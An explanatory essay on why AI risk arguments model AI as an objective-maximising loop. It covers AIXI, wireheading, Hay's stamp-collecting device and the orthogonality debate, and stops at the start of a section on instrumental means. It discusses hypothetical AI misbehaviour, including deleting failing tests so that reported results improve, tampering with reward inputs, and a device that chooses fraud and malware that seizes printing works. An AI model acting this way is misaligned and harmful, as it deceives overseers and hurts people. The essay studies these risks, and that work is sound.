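# AI as a loop that maximises an objective: why arguments about AI risk start from this picture

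## What does it mean to treat a system as a loop that maximises an objective?

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous start from a simple description of an AI system. The system receives inputs, predicts the results of each available action, and takes the action whose predicted results score highest on some objective. It then receives new inputs and repeats the cycle. People who worry about AI value this description because it doesn't assume that the system has feelings, awareness or ill will. If the loop alone can lead to harm, machines' lack of emotions is little reassurance. A popular thought experiment about a device built to collect stamps uses this description, as do several more technical arguments.

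The picture comes from mainstream computer science. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) calls it the "standard model" of AI, in which people supply the objective and build a machine that achieves it. Writers on AI safety adopted it almost unchanged. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Agent*, by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby, describes a rational agent in the same terms. The agent holds beliefs about its surroundings, predicts what each available action would lead to, and picks the one that scores highest on its utility function. How far arguments about AI risk succeed depends partly on what this picture contains and how closely real systems match it.

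### The loop

An agent, in this usage, is a system described as receiving inputs from an environment and choosing actions that affect it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, gives the examples of a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program that takes in keystrokes and file contents and puts out new files and network packets. The environment is whatever the inputs come from and the actions affect. "Choosing" means only that some process, which need not involve deliberation, returns one item from a set of possible actions.

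Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent produces an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The running record is the history:

$$h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \ldots a_t o_t$$

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy $\pi$ as a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, so that $a_{t+1} = \pi(h_t)$. In principle, any policy could be written out as an enormous table with a row for each history. Russell and Norvig do this for a toy vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares. It sucks if the current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The table specifies the behaviour completely but not the mechanism that produces it, so a printed list and a sophisticated planner could share the same policy.

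### Choosing by expected score

A policy can be anything, including pressing keys at random. The maximising picture adds one particular way of filling in the table. After history $h$, take the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid h, a)\, U(s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible outcomes. $P(s \mid h, a)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent takes action $a$, given the history $h$. $U(s)$ is the score of that outcome on the agent's objective. Multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding the results gives the action's expected utility, and "arg max" picks the action with the largest sum.

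Suppose a navigation program must pick one of two routes. The motorway takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 60 if there is a jam, and the program estimates a 20% chance of a jam. The back road always takes 35 minutes. If the objective is minus the travel time in minutes, the motorway's expected score is $0.8 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times (-60) = -28$ and the back road's is $-35$, so the program picks the motorway.

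| Objective | Chance of a jam | Motorway | Back road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the minutes taken | 20% | −28 | −35 | Motorway |
| Minus the minutes taken | 50%, after a report of an accident | −40 | −35 | Back road |
| 1 if the trip takes under 40 minutes, otherwise 0 | 20% | 0.8 | 1 | Back road |

The accident report changes the history, and therefore the predicted probabilities, while the deadline changes only the objective. Someone who saw only the car turning onto the back road could not tell which had happened.

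A maximiser in this sense can choose correctly and still get a bad result, because the rule concerns expected scores. Taking the motorway is still the correct choice even if it jams on the day. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a man who makes a rational decision to cross an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner.

The rule is much older than computers. Russell traces it back to Aristotle, who held that deliberation takes the end as given and looks for means. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added probabilities, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced sums of money with utility, an internal measure of value. In the twentieth John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Related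 fields use the same structure under other names. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. AI researchers adopted the idea as their field formed in the 1940s and 1950s, and Russell and Norvig organise their textbook around it.

Most decisions come in sequences, and operations researchers and economists worked out the usual way of handling them. In a Markov decision process the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so the agent can forget the rest of the history. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a numerical reward $R(s,a)$ at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The best achievable value of a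 state then satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The value of a position is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. In reinforcement learning, the agent is not given the probabilities or rewards in advance and must discover them by acting. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, presents this as an extension of planning. The Markov assumption is restrictive. In poker, for instance, the visible cards are not enough to describe the current state, because earlier bets carry information about the hidden cards.

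Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example in which looking ahead overturns the obvious choice. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac18$ and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \ldots = 1$. Always taking the risky one is worth only $2 \times (\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \ldots) = \tfrac23$, because the chance that the interaction is still going also halves at every step, including the first. The objective has no term for survival, but the safe policy is the better of the two because no reward arrives after the interaction ends.

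### Four parts, and three machines

Later arguments about risk rely on four separable parts of this picture. The world model, $P$ in the formula, is whatever the system uses to predict the results of its possible actions. The objective is the scoring function $U$. The search over actions is the arg max, which compares candidate actions and returns the best. The action channel is the set of things the system can do to the world. *Ideal agent*, a page by Dovetail, a group that studies the structure of agents, makes nearly the same division into value representation, world model and planning. It also separates two meanings of "utility maximiser". In the behavioural meaning, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the system's choices fit some utility function. In the structural meaning, which Dovetail prefers, the system runs an algorithm that maximises utility by construction.

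A wall thermostat shows how much those meanings can differ. It has an input (the temperature at its sensor), two actions (heating on, heating off) and a one-line policy (on below 19 degrees, off above 21). Russell lists thermostats, corporations and nations among the things the concept of an agent applies to. We can also write down an objective for the thermostat, such as minus the distance between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. But the thermostat has no world model and doesn't compare actions. Its designer worked out beforehand what switching on the heating would do and built in the answer. If a candle keeps the sensor warm, the heating stays off even when the rest of the room is freezing.

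We can inspect all four parts of a chess program. The world model is the rules of the game. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Bill Hibbard, 2011) uses chess as its example of an environment that a designer knows completely and can program in from the start. The objective can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The search works through moves, replies and replies to replies. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates the value of the positions there. Even this textbook maximiser therefore only approximates the formula. The action channel consists of legal moves. However well the program plays, it will not bribe its opponent, because bribery is neither among its actions nor in its model of the world.

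Current coding assistants are language agents, which repeatedly run a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) with tools, memory and an assigned task. The inputs are the user's request, file contents and error messages from failed tests. The model outputs text, and surrounding software uses some of that text to edit files and run commands. This is very close to Russell and Norvig's software agent, and it can act in far more ways than a chess program can. To fix bugs, the network must also predict something about what its edits will do.

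A coding assistant clearly runs in a loop, but it is harder to tell whether it has an objective and searches for actions that maximise it. A request to make the tests pass describes a goal in words, but typically no line of code assigns a number to every outcome. The model generates its next action piece by piece, usually without scoring a list of alternatives, although it may write out a plan and compare options as it does so. Whether that amounts to a search, and whether training has produced something inside the network that functions as $U$, depends on the particular system.

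Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not try to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They note that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would not help us understand the calculator.

### What the objective scores

The notation $U(s)$ leaves open whether $s$ is an input, a state of the world or a history. Suppose a coding assistant has to repair a bug. An objective on inputs scores what the assistant receives as input, such as the number of tests that the screen reports as passing. An objective on states of the world scores the program itself, by whether it now works. An objective on histories scores the whole record of actions and observations, so the score can depend on how the assistant got the result. For example, it could give zero to any record in which the assistant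 opened a folder that the user had put off limits.

These objectives favour different actions once the assistant can edit the tests. Deleting a failing test improves the reported result but leaves the program as broken as before. A history-based objective could penalise the deletion, since the history includes it, but only if somebody anticipated it.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the weakness of input-based objectives in an argument that Hibbard retells. They give the agent a "delusion box", a device that can alter its observations before it receives them. The agent can use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1 at every step, whereas without the box it earns some lower average $r$. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. With $r = 0.8$, using the box is better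 once $p$ exceeds about 0.83, and exploration can bring $p$ arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard notes that the arguments fall short of complete proofs, but they illustrate that an agent with an objective on inputs values the world only as a source of inputs. The result is usually called wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

Russell and Norvig recommend scoring the state of the environment. If a vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, it can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Giving it a point for each clean square at each moment avoids this. However, the agent has access to the floor only through its sensors. Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its whole history, then compute utility on that model. He compares this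 to caring about his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen, out of sight. Their happiness matters to him, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would corrupt his beliefs about where they are.

This only partly solves the problem. Hibbard accepts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and a learned model is always an approximation. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) goes further, giving an example in which maximising a utility function on states still leads to self-delusion.

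A function of the agent's history is the most general objective that can be defined on its own records, and a sum of rewards is one example. Wyeth and Hutter develop the mathematics for agents with (continuous) utility functions of this kind. The drawback of this generality is that any behaviour maximises some function of histories. Using histories also doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. The objection in the LessWrong post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* is that a history contains only what the agent did and observed, and what happened outside may differ from that record.

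### AIXI, the idealised case

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the loop with a general theory of learning and obtained a fully specified ideal agent, which he called AIXI. It scores inputs: each observation $o$ comes with a reward $r$, and the agent maximises the total. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. (He uses $U$ for a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program; $T$ here avoids a clash with utility.)

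$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \big] \sum_{q \,:\, T(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- Each $q$ is a program, and each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Fed the agent's actions, it prints out observations and rewards. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that reproduce everything the agent has received so far, together with the possible future under consideration.
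- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long. Every extra bit halves it. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple hypotheses dominate until the evidence rules them out.
- The bracket $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$.
- The alternating "max" and "Σ" look ahead through time. At its own turns the agent picks the best action, and at the environment's turns it averages over what might come back. Chess programs search in a similar way, with an opponent's best reply in place of the average.
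- The "arg max" on the far left returns only the next action. After the environment responds, the entire calculation starts again.

In this formula, the sum over programs is the world model, the bracket is the objective, the alternation is the search, and the symbols $a$ are the action channel. AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum once they contradict the record. It also needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, explain that actions that reduce useful uncertainty already raise expected future reward, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough.

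No computer can evaluate the expression. It sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify which ones. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) attributes this to the sum over all environments and the use of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Hutter calls the expression "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could output a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, but nothing would indicate when it had got there.

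*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) constructs a bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that outperforms any other agent within fixed limits on running time and program length, but it also needs far more computation than anyone has. A much rougher approximation that did run learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

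Theorists use AIXI roughly as engineers use ideal engines, as an upper bound on performance. No agent earns more expected reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight, though a specialised program can still beat AIXI at a particular task. Genewein and colleagues compare it with thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. AIXI also makes loose questions precise enough to analyse. Hutter lists several that he considered mostly unexplored, including whether a pure reward maximiser would tamper with its own reward system, copy itself, or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

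Results about AIXI still need care, because its good behaviour depends on the starting weights, which the choice of universal machine affects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Hutter, under which the agent believes strongly that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent may never depart from the policy, and so may never find out that it is wrong.

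A gap that matters more for arguments about risk is that AIXI cannot represent itself as an object in its world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. They consider it an open question how closely today's language agents, with their planning software and reinforcement learning, match AIXI. A theorem about AIXI is therefore evidence about what unlimited maximisation would look like, and only indirect evidence about current AI products.

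### What the picture leaves out

None of these formulas has a term for experience. A reward is a number on the input channel, and that definition doesn't tell us whether receiving it feels like anything. Hutter imagines AIXI controlling a humanoid robot, with a reward that combines a teacher's approval and the robot's "well-being", meaning things like its battery level and the condition of its parts. The formulas also treat language like any other input. Observations can be camera images or sentences, and AIXI would have to learn to speak from scratch. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware even in the limited technical sense of having and using a model of itself, and he leaves the question of consciousness to philosophers.

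The description of an agent leaves these things out without denying that an agent can have them. Humans fit the description too, and have all of them. Leaving them out means that someone arguing that AI is dangerous has fewer premises to defend. Russell thinks they need only assume that the machine is highly competent and that people cannot state completely and correctly what they want. On his account, people themselves would give the machine its harmful objectives, so it would not have to become conscious and invent its own.

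## How could such a system do great harm without a human-like mind?

Nick Hay, a computer scientist, wrote a short story about a machine that consists of little more than the loop. In "The Stamp Collecting Device", a keen stamp collector who is also an AI enthusiast builds a device to enlarge the collection. The design has four steps, according to the long extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*:

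1. The device runs for one year. It has an internet connection, through which it sends and receives packets, the small blocks of data that computers exchange.
2. It contains a model of the universe. The model captures how likely each state of the world is, predicts the packets that will arrive, and simulates the effects of any packets the device might send.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected.
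4. The device sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

The internet connection is the action channel, the count is the objective, and steps 3 and 4 are the search. The count covers actual stamps in the world rather than the device's inputs, so a sequence that only faked a reading of a billion stamps would score no higher.

### Choosing by stamps alone

Here are five sequences that the device might compare, with invented numbers.

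| Packets sent over the year | Predicted stamps | Predicted side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled data that every server discards | 0 | None |
| Bids in online auctions | 900 | The collector runs out of money |
| Polite emails asking other collectors for spares | 6,000 | Mild annoyance |
| Orders placed with stolen card numbers | 170,000 | Thousands of people lose money |
| Malicious software that takes over printing works, paper mills and their suppliers | 90 billion | Shortages of food, power and medicine, and many deaths |

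Step 4 uses only the middle column, so the device picks the bottom row. It would pick the same row if the right-hand column were blank or said "ends world hunger". The model may well predict the shortages and deaths in detail, because predicting the number of stamps requires it. But they affect the choice only if they change that number. For example, if the shortages would halt the presses in March, the device would look for a plan that kept the printers alive until the end of the year.

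Good behaviour can also be misleading. Suppose a cruder device could find only the first three rows. It would send the polite emails, and its owner might conclude that it was considerate. But it would have the same objective as the better device, with fewer rows to choose from.

In Hay's example, when the collector switches on the device, "the world stops, filled with stamps". Hay considers whether the device might realise that the collector didn't have this in mind, look for a better goal, or be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He replies that we don't have to guess, because we have the complete design, and none of its steps involves asking questions. Each of these responses would need an extra step that the builder left out. The one-year limit doesn't help much either, because it restricts how long the device runs, not how much it does in that time.

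### What Hay takes for granted

Hay gives the device an accurate model, an exhaustive search and a broad action channel. Nobody could build the exhaustive search, because there are too many possibilities to check. A full-sized internet packet typically carries up to 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so there are $2^{12000}$ possible packets of that size, roughly a 1 followed by 3,600 zeros. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about $10^{80}$, and the device would have to compare whole sequences of packets. But a system can do harm without an exhaustive search. It only has to find one of the lower rows of the table, and human criminals come up with card fraud and malicious software without checking every alternative.

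The accurate model may be the bigger assumption. A search for the highest predicted score will also find the model's worst mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that sending a certain string of gibberish will make the world's printers produce endless stamps. The device will send the gibberish, and nothing will happen. A powerful search combined with a mediocre model would therefore often fail harmlessly. To be as dangerous as Hay's device, a system needs a model that stays reliable for the strange plans that score highest, even though it probably has the least evidence about those plans. Hay also assumes a working stamp counter, but nobody knows how to write a function that counts the stamps in any possible future of the world.

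The action channel is the most realistic part of Hay's story. A language agent with a browser and a payment card can already do much of what a person can do online, but it doesn't compare every possible sequence of packets, and its model of the world is patchy. A chess program has the model and the search, but it can only move pieces. Hay combined in one machine several abilities that existing systems have separately or in part. He uses the story to argue what would follow from that combination, and doesn't estimate when or whether anyone will build it.

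### Optimisation without a mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, arrived at the same loop through fiction. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he had seen human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, since human intelligence looks ahead while natural selection tries everything out in reality. A third case came from a science-fiction story he never finished, which involved something like his "Outcome Pump", an imaginary physical effect that works across time and restricts which outcomes can occur. If the effect makes C certain, then B, which leads to C, must also happen, and so must A, which leads to B.

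If someone sets such a pump so that the collector's album is full on Friday, a parcel of stamps has to arrive by Thursday, and somebody has to post it on Wednesday. The sender might be a dealer or a thief, because both histories end with a full album. The pump doesn't plan or evolve, and nothing in it resembles thought.

Yudkowsky generalised from these three cases, using "optimization process" for anything that steers the future into a narrow range of the possible outcomes. He preferred this term to talking about goals, because people who hear "goal" imagine somebody who wants something. They then wonder whether the machine will be wise enough to pick better goals, or will realise that the programmers meant something else. Those questions make sense for a person but are hard even to state for an Outcome Pump. Hay's imagined critics ask almost the same questions about the stamp collector.

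In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure the strength of such a process. It requires a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them:

$$\text{optimisation power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number ranked at least as high as the actual one}}$$

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has about 20 bits of power. If the five rows in the table were the only possibilities and all counted equally, getting the polite emails would take $\log_2(5/3)$, or 0.7 bits, and getting the malicious software would take $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits.

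Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, meaning optimisation power divided by the resources used. One commenter on the essay pointed out that if we ignore resource use, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Hay's device is therefore an extremely powerful but extremely inefficient optimiser, and someone could reasonably deny that it is intelligent at all. Yudkowsky answers that if a machine outputs a series of actions that kills everyone, whether we call it "really intelligent" makes no difference to the victims.

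Yudkowsky thinks the concept is useful for describing a system when we can predict the result more easily than the steps. An opponent of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would win, but not which moves it would make. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about his awakening objected that many minds, including the commenter's own, don't work like the loop Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected-utility maximisers. Advanced AI won't necessarily fall into this category just because the category exists.

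Rob Miles presented the thought experiment to a general audience in an eight-minute video about a "deadly stamp collector" on the YouTube channel Computerphile. TheTVDB's episode listing, *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), dates the video to 17 June 2015.

That April, Nate Soares (2015) had used a stamp-collecting robot in *The Stamp Collector* to correct a different misunderstanding. In his fable, some philosophers notice that the robot has access to the world only through its sensors and an internal model. They decide that it must be maximising a stamp counter inside its head, not collecting stamps. An experimenter offers the robot either one stamp or ten added to its counter, and it takes the stamp. The philosophers then conclude that the robot must get some inner "stampyness" from refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter.

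In Soares's simpler explanation, the robot ranks actions by the number of stamps it predicts they will bring. No step involves a feeling of satisfaction, and the actions have no value apart from their results. He grants that somebody could build a robot that maximised its counter, but we could tell the two apart in the experiment because that robot would take the ten points. Hay's device doesn't need to enjoy having stamps either.

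### When the objective leaves something out

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes Russell's general version of the problem, which applies to more than stamps. If a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the solution terrible. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

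When a system pushes something outside its objective to an extreme, it is usually because the two share resources. Suppose a program divides 100 staff hours between answering calls and checking equipment, and scores one point per call. Every hour moved from checks to calls raises the score, so the program ends with 100 hours of calls and no checks. The colour of the office walls uses no staff hours, so it will probably stay the same. Russell is therefore right to say that this happens "often", since not everything outside the objective is affected.

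In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which maximising an objective is bound to do harm. They describe the world by $L$ attributes. A person values all of them and always prefers more of each, but physical limits rule out unlimited amounts of everything. A robot acts on the person's behalf, but its objective covers only $J$ of the attributes, where $J$ is smaller than $L$.

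Their example is a service that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of people's engagement ($B$), the diversity of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). The true value is $A+B+C+D$. Limited attention and screen space impose the constraint $A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2 \le 100$. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the system's objective is only $A+B$. Suppose the system starts with $A$ and $B$ at 1 and $C$ and $D$ at 7, then raises $A$ and $B$ at the expense of $C$ and $D$.

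| $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Objective, $A+B$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For a long time, pursuing the incomplete objective also raises the true value, which climbs from 16 to 20. A designer who stopped watching then would call the system a success. After that, each further gain in the objective lowers the true value. The last step raises the objective by 1% and uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

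In this table the damage stops at 14.14, because I have not let any attribute fall below zero.

 

Their main theorem removes that floor. It holds under these conditions:

- The objective stays fixed. It is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes, and omits at least one that the person values.
- The robot keeps going until the objective is as high as the physical limits allow, or rises without end if they set no maximum.
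- For every level of true value $u$, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the robot will sooner or later reduce true value to any level we name, or below it, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whatever algorithm the robot uses. The reasoning is simplest when the robot settles on a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the objective, and score higher. So every omitted attribute must end at its minimum.

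The result depends on the compactness condition. Suppose the true value is $A+B$, the limit is $A+B \le 10$, and the robot maximises $A$ alone. It will reduce $B$ indefinitely, but each unit lost from $B$ becomes a unit of $A$, so the true value stays at 10. Serious loss occurs only if people want a balance between attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough, given some technical assumptions. Each further unit of an attribute must matter less and less relative to how much of the limit it uses up. Many things people value seem to be like this, including food, safety and free time.

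The theorem is also about a robot that someone leaves running on one objective. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, gains in the objective are real gains. People can also do well if they keep revising the objective, as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Companies revise their objectives all the time, so the theorem describes an ordinary recommendation system under supervision poorly. It is a much better fit for Hay's collector, who sets the objective once.

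An objective can include everything important and still lead to very bad results. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can wait at a useful intermediate stage or move on to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the objective mistakenly gives the intermediate stage a small reward too, $M/20$ per step. If each trip to the goal takes, say, 1,000 steps, going there earns about $M/1000$ per step on average. Waiting earns fifty times as much, so the best policy under this objective never reaches the goal.

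Asking for a moderate amount seems safer than asking for the maximum. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that it reduces the benefit of controlling the world, but argues that uncertainty brings some of the benefit back. Suppose the collector wants exactly 15 stamps, and the device's score is $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number that arrive. The expected score splits into two parts:

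$$E\big[-(v-15)^2\big] = -\operatorname{var}(v) - \big(E[v]-15\big)^2$$

An ordinary order for 15 stamps almost eliminates the second part but leaves the variance. If one stamp goes missing in the post 5% of the time, the expected score is −0.05. A plan that takes control of the postal route and removes anyone who might interfere could bring this to −0.0001, and a maximiser that finds the plan will choose it. A modest target can therefore lead to extreme actions, because the expected score keeps rising as the outcome gets closer to certain. The improvement is tiny, so even a small penalty for interfering with people would have outweighed it if the collector had included one.

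### Would an intelligent system see that its goal is foolish?

Some viewers of Miles's video complained that a machine that buried the world in stamps would be an idiot, not a superintelligence. Miles answered that stupidity is always relative to something. A belief can be stupid given the evidence, and an instrumental goal, which serves a further goal, can be stupid if it serves that goal badly. For example, finding a pogo stick is a stupid goal for someone who wants to reach a distant town. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, so that goal can't be stupid in this way. Collecting stamps looks foolish to us because it would do little for what people want.

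Nick Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). With some caveats, he holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The two are "orthogonal" like the axes of a graph, where you can't infer the position on one from the position on the other. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so a person can accept it and still think that nobody will ever build a stamp maximiser.

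Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally, because an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, and he takes "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals in varied situations. The thesis is then easy to support for idealised agents such as AIXI, which works with whatever reward signal we give it.

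For machines that could exist, Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is some goal $G$ that no efficient system can have. A society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build such a system would then have to fail, and no training or evolution could produce one. The society couldn't even pursue $G$ effectively itself, although people have pursued all sorts of goals when paid or threatened. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. He draws the weaker conclusion that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's final goals, and doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for systems people could build.

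His best argument involves an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If we connect it to a more ordinary AI with goal $G$, that AI can ask what each available action would lead to, then take the one that best achieves $G$. Together they form a superintelligent system with goal $G$. Hay's device has much the same structure, with a universal predictor in step 2 and a stamp counter attached to it in step 3. Anyone who thinks that sufficient intelligence rules out foolish goals must explain why the predictor would stop working when we attach a counter for a foolish goal.

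Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Olle Häggström sets out their objection and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In their view, the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can reflect on their ends and reason about ethics, so a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence could too. Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent Go player. Believers in AI risk readily suppose it will work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never work out that killing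 all humans is bad, or that it should reconsider its goal.

Häggström agrees that the machine could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but its conclusion depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent system would avoid the false belief that it is. If "bad" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can know that killing is bad and still do it.

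A paperclip maximiser that reflects on whether to switch to ecosystem preservation also needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Until it switches, that standard is the number of paperclips, and it will usually get more of them by keeping its goal. Häggström imagines an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation, and promises it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then rewrites its goal for the sake of paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases do not refute a weaker version, on which nearly every pairing is possible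 in some environment.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see beyond its narrow view and recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which the critics deny.

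The critics would be right if morality could motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent. Häggström thinks this requires three contested philosophical claims to all be true. There must be an objectively true morality (moral realism), intelligent agents must be able to discover it (which he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing it must compel them to act on it (moral internalism). The last claim conflicts with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book, notes that Bostrom avoids relying on Hume. He argues that even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent could have other motives strong enough to overwhelm them.

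Häggström doubts that all three claims are true, but he gives them some probability and lowers his estimate of the danger accordingly. Even if all three were true, human survival wouldn't be guaranteed. If the true morality says only that pleasure should be as great as possible, a machine that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position, in which machines that revise their goals as they become more intelligent might settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and would need to give a machine an initial goal close to a stable one that people could accept.

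*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more recent objection, based on biology. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This challenges the Oracle argument, which assumes that we can detach an excellent predictor from one set of values and connect it to another. It doesn't prove that such a separation is impossible, because the way intelligence evolved in animals may not be the only way to produce it. Even if intelligence always comes with values, those values needn't favour people, just as a tapeworm's don't. If machines acquire abilities and values together, their values will depend on how people train them.

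## Why would systems with different objectives seek the same means?

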